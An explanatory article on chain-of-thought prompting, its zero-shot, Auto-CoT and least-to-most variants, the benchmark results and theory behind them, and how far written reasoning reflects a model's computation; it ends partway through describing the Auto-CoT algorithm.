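# Automatic chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting: how they elicit multi-step reasoning, and how far that reasoning reflects the model's computation

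## Prompts, demonstrations and step-by-step answers

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) showed that the largest models of the time solved far more arithmetic word problems with these steps than without them. Two methods from the same year build on that result. Auto-CoT has the model write the worked examples for the prompt, which people had been writing by hand. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a hard problem into easier subproblems and solve them in order.

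All of these methods produce text that looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Testing whether the model actually reached its answer that way requires different experiments from testing whether the answer is right.

### Tokens and in-context learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $K$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

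$$P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(t_k \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

The software can pick greedily, always taking the most probable token, which gives one fixed output for a prompt. It can also sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can differ between runs. With either method, each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. If the model writes "23 - 20 = 3" halfway through an answer, that 3 is part of the input for every later token.

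Researchers used to adapt a model to a task mainly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of examples and so changing its parameters (the numbers set by training). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could often perform a task without fine-tuning. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, the model supplies the French, and its parameters don't change. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. They distinguished few-shot prompts, which contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, from zero-shot prompts, which contained only an instruction. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training.

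### One problem, four prompts

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. There are four common ways to give a model this problem.

The simplest method is ordinary zero-shot prompting. The prompt contains only the question, followed by words such as "The answer is", so the model has to answer immediately.

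Ordinary few-shot prompting puts other questions and their answers before the question the model has to answer. In the illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the prompt gives the answer, 11, with no explanation. The model then answered 27 to the question about apples.

Few-shot chain of thought uses the same tennis-ball example but puts the reasoning between the question and the answer. Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. This time the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. A worked example with a question, its reasoning and its answer is called a demonstration, and the reasoning part is called the rationale. When people write the demonstrations, the method is also called manual chain of thought.

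Zero-shot chain of thought does without examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model carry on from there. Their method needs two calls to the model:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the instruction. The model writes its reasoning.
2. The second prompt repeats all of that text, reasoning included, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a script takes the first number in the completion.

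The second call is needed because the first prompt doesn't set a format for the answer. With only an instruction, the answer may appear anywhere in the reasoning. Demonstrations that all end with sentences like "The answer is 11" lead the model to end the same way, so a script can find the answer without a second call.

### The benchmarks

Most of the early evidence comes from arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. MultiArith contains shorter, easier word problems that still need more than one step. Last-letter concatenation tests whether a model can follow a simple procedure on text by asking it to join the last letters of a list of words ("Amy Brown" gives "yn").

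Two broader tests matter more for newer models. MMLU covers knowledge of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, with multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists even when they can use a search engine.

### The experiments of 2022

Cobbe and colleagues had already found evidence that steps help. Their model with 6 billion parameters reached 20.6% accuracy on GSM8K when fine-tuned on full solutions, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly. Wei and colleagues showed that a prompt could replace the fine-tuning. They wrote eight step-by-step demonstrations by hand and used the same eight on all but one of their arithmetic benchmarks, without tuning the wording. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% with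 question-answer examples to 56.9% with the step-by-step demonstrations. GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions so that the best one can be selected.

The gains were large only on hard problems. On word problems that need a single operation, GPT-3 already scored 90.9% without step-by-step answers, and its score fell to 88.8% with them.

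Chain-of-thought prompting also seemed to need a large model. With it, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. They wrote that the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM improved from 9.6% to 29.9%.

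Size was probably not the only factor even then. Kojima and colleagues tried the instruction alone on three of the largest models in the GPT-3 family, which scored 19.0%, 47.8% and 78.7% on MultiArith. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the second and third models, but the names suggest that all three were about the same size. The second and third had extra training to follow instructions.

For grade-school arithmetic, later work showed that the size threshold reported in 2022 was specific to prompting the models of that time. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning on synthetic problems with solutions written as Python code raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it above 80%. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated from their own fine-tuning results and estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10<sup>16</sup>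 parameters.

Kojima and colleagues ran all four kinds of prompt on one model, text-davinci-002, the strongest of the three above. The accuracies, in per cent, are these:

| Prompt | Added to the question | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing but a cue for the answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot | Eight questions with answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
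| Few-shot chain of thought | Eight demonstrations | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The surprise is the third row. One sentence, with no examples at all, beat eight question-answer pairs by a wide margin and recovered most of what the hand-written demonstrations gave. (The 48.7% in the last row is the same model and the same eight demonstrations for which Wei and colleagues report 46.9%. Gaps of a couple of points between papers mean little.)

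Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith, and accuracy depended on the wording. "Let's think step by step" did best, and the single word "First," came close at 77.3%. "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase at all. To improve accuracy, the phrase has to lead the model to write reasoning.

The cue for the final answer can also distort a comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, zero-shot chain of thought appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues shortened the cue in the ordinary zero-shot prompt from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", the baseline rose to 54.3%, which eliminated the gain. On MultiArith, chain of thought's lead stayed above 56 points with either cue.

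With the instruction alone, the model also made a characteristic mistake, which was to reach the right answer and then keep calculating until it had a wrong one. In one MultiArith problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and the question is what the ride cost him. The model correctly worked out that he used 9 tickets, worth 81 dollars, but then subtracted 81 from the 117 dollars that all the tickets had cost and answered 36. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model stopped at 81.

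Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. They warned that this would hold less well for multiple-choice questions, where a model can easily reach the right option through wrong reasoning. They also described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open problem. That caveat deserves more weight than the description, because reading the solutions can show that the mathematics is good but not that the model used it to get the answer.

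### Self-consistency and reasoning models

Two later developments come up throughout the literature on these methods.

The first is self-consistency, from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Instead of one greedy chain of thought, the model samples several for the same question, and the most common final answer wins. With $m$ samples and final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the method returns

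$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if sample $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The bet is that correct lines of reasoning, however different, meet at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole output, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely. The price is roughly forty times as much text for each question, and the vote only works where answers can match exactly, as numbers do and essays do not.

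Self-consistency also narrows the gap between the two ways of asking for steps. When Kojima and colleagues combined it with the bare instruction on PaLM 540B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.0% to 70.1%, about four points below the figure with demonstrations.

The other development was the reasoning model, which is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. During this training the model attempts a problem many times, and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. For a mathematics problem the reward can be simply 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, in which case nothing checks the steps directly. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of this type, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Because such models write out steps with or without an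 instruction or a demonstration, the accuracies measured in 2022 are a poor guide to how much either would add today.

### Two costs of demonstrations

Hand-written demonstrations gave the best results in 2022, but someone had to write new ones for each kind of task. Demonstrations written for a different kind of task could be much worse than none. When Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, it scored 27.0% with demonstrations about everyday common sense, 78.7% with the instruction alone, and 88.2% with demonstrations that matched the task.

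How much it matters who writes the rationales depends on the task. In the Wei paper, three co-authors each wrote rationales for the same questions, and the LaMDA model scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with them on GSM8K. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone, the best set gave 99.6% and the worst 71.4%. Some of that gap may be noise, since reordering the worst set changed its score with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Still, in a preliminary test on reversing a five-item list, two co-authors could not write demonstrations that worked at all, while a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites the 28-point gap on the coin task as a reason to automate the writing. Its method, Auto-CoT, groups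 questions into clusters, takes one from each and has the model write a rationale for each selected question.

The other drawback is that accuracy falls when the test problem is harder than the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues prompted PaLM 540B with two-word demonstrations of last-letter concatenation. The model solved about 99% of new problems with two words, 94.8% with three and 63.0% with four. They counted this as a success, which is fair because the model failed on the longer lists without rationales.

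In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) interpreted the same decline as a limit of chain-of-thought prompting. They gave another OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, demonstrations with lists of two and three words, then tested it on increasingly long lists. Accuracy fell from 84.2% at four words to 31.8% at twelve, although longer lists only require more steps of the same procedure. Using eight demonstrations raised accuracy at twelve words only to 38.4%. Their remedy, least-to-most prompting, has the model solve the shorter lists first and build each longer answer on the one before.

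## Why writing out steps changes the answer, and on which tasks

A model writes a chain of thought using only the prompt and its own parameters, so the chain adds no new facts to the problem. There are two main explanations of why it can still improve the answer. The computational explanation is that writing steps lets a model carry out more operations in sequence than it can before producing a single token. The statistical explanation is that steps let a model connect facts that rarely appear together in its training data through a series of facts that do. Both can be true, and they apply to different questions.

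### Fixed depth and a flipped coin

The models in this literature are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms what was collected. The model uses the last layer's numbers at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

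All the positions in a layer are computed in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run one after another. A network with 80 layers has 80 rounds of computation to produce the next token, whether the question is easy or hard. That token is then added to the input, which makes a result that took 80 layers to compute available to the first layer.

Take a coin that starts heads up. Ana flips it, Ben doesn't, Cara flips it and Dan flips it. Let heads be 0 and tails be 1, and let $f_i$ be 1 if person $i$ flips the coin and 0 otherwise. The state after each person is

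$$s_i = (s_{i-1} + f_i) \bmod 2, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

A model that writes down the coin's state after each person's turn produces "tails, tails, heads, tails". To write each word, it needs only the previous word and what that person did, so the four-hundredth step is about as easy as the fourth.

A model that has to answer immediately must get from the list of actions to the final state inside its layers. If it updated the state once per layer, a long enough list would exhaust them. But the coin allows a shortcut, because only the number of flips matters:

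$$s_n = (f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n) \bmod 2$$

Three people flipped the coin, and three is odd, so it shows tails. Attention can combine values from many positions at once, which suits counting. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a one-layer transformer was deep enough for this problem.

It is harder to track five marked cups in a row as each person rearranges them, because the order of the moves matters and counting them doesn't help. A network could merge neighbouring moves in pairs, reducing 1,000 moves to 500, then 250, and eventually to one overall rearrangement after ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists widely believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can handle lists of moves of every length,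 but this hasn't been proved.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. With the arrangement written out after every move, the transformers solved it. Training on steps also supplies more information about the task, which could by itself explain the gain. To test this, they trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate arrangements without feeding them back as input. These did not solve the task well, so the gain came from having the earlier results as input.

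### The theorems and their assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the set of solvable problems grows with the number of tokens written before the answer. For an input of length $n$ and $t(n)$ written tokens, they proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

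Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many written tokens. It includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. It includes nothing that needs memory beyond about $t(n) + \log n$. They also proved an upper limit on running time, and together the results give this picture:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
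|---|---|
| None | At most the class TC<sup>0</sup>: problems for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the class P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

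The coin has two possible states and the row of cups has 120, so a transformer can track either one by writing one token, or a small fixed number of tokens, per move. If it writes a number of tokens proportional to $n^2$, it can also determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

The positive results assume idealised networks in which attention splits equally between the positions it selects and ignores all others, and no position can attend to itself. The networks also need a slightly generalised form of normalisation, the operation that rescales numbers between layers. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions. Both sets of results allow the number of digits in the network's internal numbers to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. The conclusion that steps add power depends on unproved conjectures, such as that TC<sup>0</sup>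 does not contain the cup problem.

Li and colleagues assumed instead that the numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real hardware. A network like that can't keep an exact count over an arbitrarily long list, so even the shortcut for the coin eventually fails. With $T$ written tokens, however, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ logic gates can solve. The proof has the transformer work through the circuit one gate at a time:

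1. The network stores the circuit's wiring in its position encodings, the numbers that mark where each token stands.
2. Attention fetches the values of the two inputs to the next gate.
3. The rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a token.
4. Later gates read that token as input, however deep in the circuit it was.

In this setting, a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ gives no such benefit, because there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel. The proof also allows a different network for each input length, which is a large departure from real language models, since they use the same parameters for every length.

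*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, gives much the same account. It places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC<sup>0</sup>, and reports that transformers with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. The tokens in the proofs are quite unlike ordinary reasoning, because each is exactly the gate value or machine state that the next operation takes as input. A language model writes sentences, and no theorem guarantees that those sentences contain the right intermediate results or that the model uses those results.

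The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without bound, whereas a large network may be able to solve an eight-step school problem within its layers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition math problems with no written reasoning, and it got 45% right.

### Facts that training data keeps apart

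Writing out steps helps with some questions that need very little computation. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often, whereas a direct answer needs one it has rarely seen.

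In probabilities, a model that wants to predict $C$ from $A$ can go through $B$:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

This works if $A$ tells the model nothing more about $C$ once it knows $B$.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps help in a simple version of this situation. The variables form a chain, each depends directly only on the one before, and the training data show only neighbouring pairs. The model minimises its prediction error plus a term that pulls its predictions towards giving every value the same probability. For two variables that never appear together, only the pull applies, so with $k$ possible values the direct prediction is always $1/k$. Going through the intermediate variables gives, on average, a mixture of the true probability $p$ and $1/k$, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on the truth. The squared biases are then

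$$\text{direct: } \left(p - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{through steps: } (1-\lambda)^2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

If there are two values, the true probability is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the direct prediction is 0.5 and the stepwise prediction averages 0.7, which is still biased but less than the direct prediction.

They then tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch on samples from artificial networks of 100 linked variables. Some transformers saw only small groups of closely linked variables, and certain pairs never appeared together in training. For those pairs, the model's predictions were much more accurate when it first generated intermediate variables, even when it chose them itself. The advantage disappeared when training samples contained nearly all the variables at once. It also disappeared when the groups in the training data did not match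 the real dependencies, because the model had no reliable links to chain together.

Generating irrelevant variables did not help, so the gain came from the content of the steps, not their number. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for pairs of variables that appeared together in the local training data. This may explain why steps add so little to common factual questions, where the model has usually seen the question and answer together. However, the experiment used data very unlike natural language, and Prystawski and colleagues consider it most relevant to zero-shot chain of thought.

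### Tokens with no content

Writing out reasoning gives a model more than extra computation, which a row of dots would also provide. Each dot adds a position with its own pass through all the layers, and these positions can work on different parts of a problem in parallel. But because the dots are fixed in advance, the model can't use them to feed intermediate results back into its first layer. Such filler tokens therefore make the computation wider but not deeper, and in theory a transformer with polynomially many of them is still confined to TC<sup>0</sup>.

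*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that the extra width can be useful. Its main task gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether there are any three whose column sums all end in zero. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both columns sum to 10. The model can use each dot to add up one pair, then check every pair against the rest of the list in the next layer. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters solved lists of six strings with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing.

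The model can represent a solution that uses the dots, but it needed special training to learn it. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained all the pairwise sums, written in a form that the model could also compute in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed around 71%, no better than when the model answered immediately. Training on ordinary sequential steps failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs.

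The 2023 models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, and Pfau and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to benefit. Newer models do benefit, without special training. Greenblatt found that counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, and that repeating the problem five times worked equally well. In *Reading Between the Dots* by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

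Brauer and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside DeepSeek V3 by converting the numbers in each layer into the tokens they most resembled. With filler dots, the values in the equations appeared through the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So filler seems to give the model more positions for its ordinary single pass, while written steps organise the calculation differently.

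On the same competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.6% when it could reason in writing, 45 points higher than when it answered immediately. Filler accounted for about 6 of those points, so extra token positions alone explain only a small part of the gain on these problems.

### Mathematics, logic and everything else

Both accounts suggest that writing out steps should help much more on some tasks than on others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences for the models of 2023 and 2024. It collected 1,218 published comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers, from 110 papers at three conferences. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. For all other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without, although the steps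 required more computation.

Because published comparisons can overstate a method's benefit, *To CoT or not to CoT?* also tests 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps improved scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and up to 41.6 on a set of harder competition problems. It made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks benefited.

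The same division appears within MMLU, where as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output. This is a rough way to identify mathematical questions. A model writes an equals sign when it starts to calculate, so the split depends partly on what the model did. Some tasks outside mathematics also benefited. Of the 14 models, 10 improved significantly on StrategyQA, whose questions need several facts, as the locality account would suggest.

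Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of problem solving benefits from written steps. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for GSM8K was a short Python program. The model then either stated the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to software that executed it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain, and working through it in writing helped much more. This fits the computational account well, because carrying out a plan is the part where each result depends on the one before. The software usually did best, so running a program often helps more than written steps even where those steps help most.

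Reasoning models show a similar division. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark with 72 domains in which long reasoning brings little or no benefit. More reasoning usually helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry and formal logic, but it helps little with simple factual recall and general knowledge.

### Models that reason when told not to

The gain from chain of thought has become harder to measure because many models now write out steps even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this in their "direct" condition. To measure the effect, they compared chain of thought with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer.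 For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens.

Across 29 open-weight models, 43% of requested answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens, and about two thirds of those contained reasoning. When instructed not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time. On competition mathematics, the long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and answers with a chain of thought 46.9%.

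The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting can therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on mathematics, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On competition problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. The 2.7-point gain is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, because the model will often write steps anyway. The 16.0-point gain is a better estimate of what the written steps contribute.

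Switching the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. More accurate models gained considerably more on competition mathematics against forced answers, but this relation almost vanished against requested answers. A small gain in a strong model may therefore only mean that it was already reasoning in the baseline.

How far this affects older results depends on their prompts. Putting five question-answer pairs in the prompt cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, which suggests that the 2022 baselines, which used eight pairs, were closer to forced answers. Sprague and colleagues did not force direct answers, but they checked that the answer came early in the output. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the median gain in the 2026 experiment was only 0.7 points. That agrees with the earlier finding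 that steps do little outside mathematics and logic. It also gives the locality account little support, since these questions require linking facts. However, the passages in the prompt may already put the facts side by side, which would remove the need to write out the link.

### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models and found that chain-of-thought prompting consistently made models do worse on three.

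The clearest case of chain-of-thought prompting lowering accuracy uses artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings from one grammar and has to judge whether a new string belongs with them. Half of the new strings do, and the others have one letter changed. Across 4,400 problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with a direct answer to 64.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse. The drops are probably because the patterns are easier to recognise than to describe, so the model replaces a good judgement with a poor verbal rule.

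Liu and colleagues report an even larger drop with OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning they could not switch off. It scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from two different models. It is also based on only 440 problems, which may have been easier than average, since GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them.

Writing out steps also reduced accuracy for all six vision models that had to recognise a face among others with the same verbal description. In the third task, models learned labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. With chain of thought, they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice.

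Writing out steps can help models on tasks where deliberation hurts people. Explaining how two inconsistent statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing the inconsistency, but writing out steps generally made models better at it, presumably because they have more knowledge of formal logic than the participants did. Steps also helped models make decisions that involved many features, which people find hard because their memory is limited. Human failures can suggest tasks where steps might hurt models, but they can't show whether steps hurt on any particular task.

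Researchers can test the effect of reasoning more cleanly on newer models that have a reasoning mode, because they can run the same model with the mode on and off. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) did this on tasks that ask a model to judge the emotion or opinion in a text. Reasoning improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on fine-grained emotions, but worsened results in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters and found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks where it was already nearly perfect.

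Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026) suggests this explains its common-sense results, in which extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models that had to infer what other people believe were more often wrong when they reasoned at length. The length itself probably caused some of the errors, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, though harder questions may also prompt longer reasoning. The models also often started from the listed options and tried to justify one. Wrong options misled them less when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options.

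## Auto-CoT: choosing demonstrations by clustering questions

When someone added "Let's think step by step" to a question, text-davinci-002 could write a rationale and an answer, which could then serve as a demonstration. But about a fifth of the answers it gave on MultiArith this way were wrong, and a prompt built from its own answers would contain some of those mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the harm these mistakes do depends on which questions go into the prompt.

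### Similar questions, repeated mistakes

An obvious choice is to show the model questions like the one it has to answer. This was already common practice for ordinary few-shot prompts, where the examples come with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tried it without any correct answers. They computed an embedding for every question, which is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. They measured the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

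$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

"Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models" gave the model eight demonstrations before each test question. These used the eight other questions most similar to the test question or, for comparison, eight picked at random. In both cases, the model wrote the rationale and answer for each demonstration using zero-shot chain of thought.

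On MultiArith, similar questions gave 82.8% and random ones 86.2%. Both beat the instruction alone (78.7%), and both fell short of hand-written demonstrations (91.7%).

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model's own rationales were at fault. GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, include human-written rationales for their training questions. With demonstrations from those sets, choosing similar questions gave higher accuracy than choosing random ones, at 48.0% against 47.6% on GSM8K and 39.7% against 36.2% on AQuA. This fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because the gaps are about five questions on GSM8K and nine on AQuA, and the dataset changed along with the rationales. Comparing correct and generated rationales on the same dataset would have been a cleaner test.

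The breakdown by question is more convincing. Of the 600 questions in MultiArith, the model got 128 wrong with the instruction alone. With similar demonstrations 46.9% of those 128 stayed wrong, and with random ones 25.8%, which is 60 questions against 33. Zhang, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In Language Models*, a later set of lecture slides, gives the error rates for the 472 questions that the model had originally got right, and they hardly differ: 9.7% with similar demonstrations and 9.4% with random ones. So similarity did its damage almost entirely on questions that the model was already getting wrong. (Together the four rates imply a gap of nearly five points between the two methods, more than the 3.4 points in the reported accuracies, so they may not all come from the same run.)

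Zhang and colleagues call this effect misleading by similarity. In their example, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8 and needs 9 minutes for each. The question is how long the rest will take, and the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. Retrieval found two other questions about the same chef:

- With 9 potatoes, 7 of them cooked and 3 minutes for each, the model had answered 21 minutes. The correct answer is 6.
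- With 13 potatoes, 5 of them cooked and 6 minutes for each, the model had correctly worked out 48 minutes for the remaining potatoes, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78.

With these demonstrations in the prompt, the model added up the time for all 15 potatoes and answered 135. With random demonstrations it answered 63, even though one of them also contained a mistake. The question in that demonstration asked for the bill at a restaurant where children eat free, and the model had added the number of children to the price of the adults' meals. That mistake was apparently too different from the potato problem for the model to repeat it.

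The model's errors were also concentrated in certain groups of questions. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 600 questions into eight clusters by their embeddings, the model had got 52.3% wrong in one cluster, compared with 21.3% overall. The clusters contain 75 questions on average, so chance alone would rarely produce an error rate far above 30% in any of them. Other datasets and other numbers of clusters showed the same pattern, which suggests that the model lacked some skill that a whole group of questions required. Most of the nearest neighbours of a test question in the worst cluster are likely to come from that cluster, and about half of those would have wrong answers.

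### The algorithm

Auto-CoT takes as input a set of questions, without answers, and the number of demonstrations, $k$. It clusters the questions and picks one from each cluster, so a cluster of questions that the model often gets wrong can supply only one demonstration.

1. **Embed the questions.** Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns sentences into embeddings, computes a vector for each token in a question and averages them.
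2. **Cluster them.** The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into $k$ clusters.
3. **Sort each cluster.** The question closest to the centre of its cluster comes first.
4. **Write a rationale.** The model answers the first question in the cluster with zero-shot chain of thought, which yields a rationale and an answer.
5. **Apply the filters.** If the question, rationale and answer pass, they become the demonstration for that cluster. If not, the algorithm returns to step 4 with the next question.
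6. **Assemble the prompt.** The $k$ demonstrations come first, then the test question, then "Let's think step by step."

K-means begins with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every question to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats both operations until the assignments settle. In doing so it reduces the total squared distance between the questions and their centres:

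$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{q \in C_i} \lVert e(q) - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

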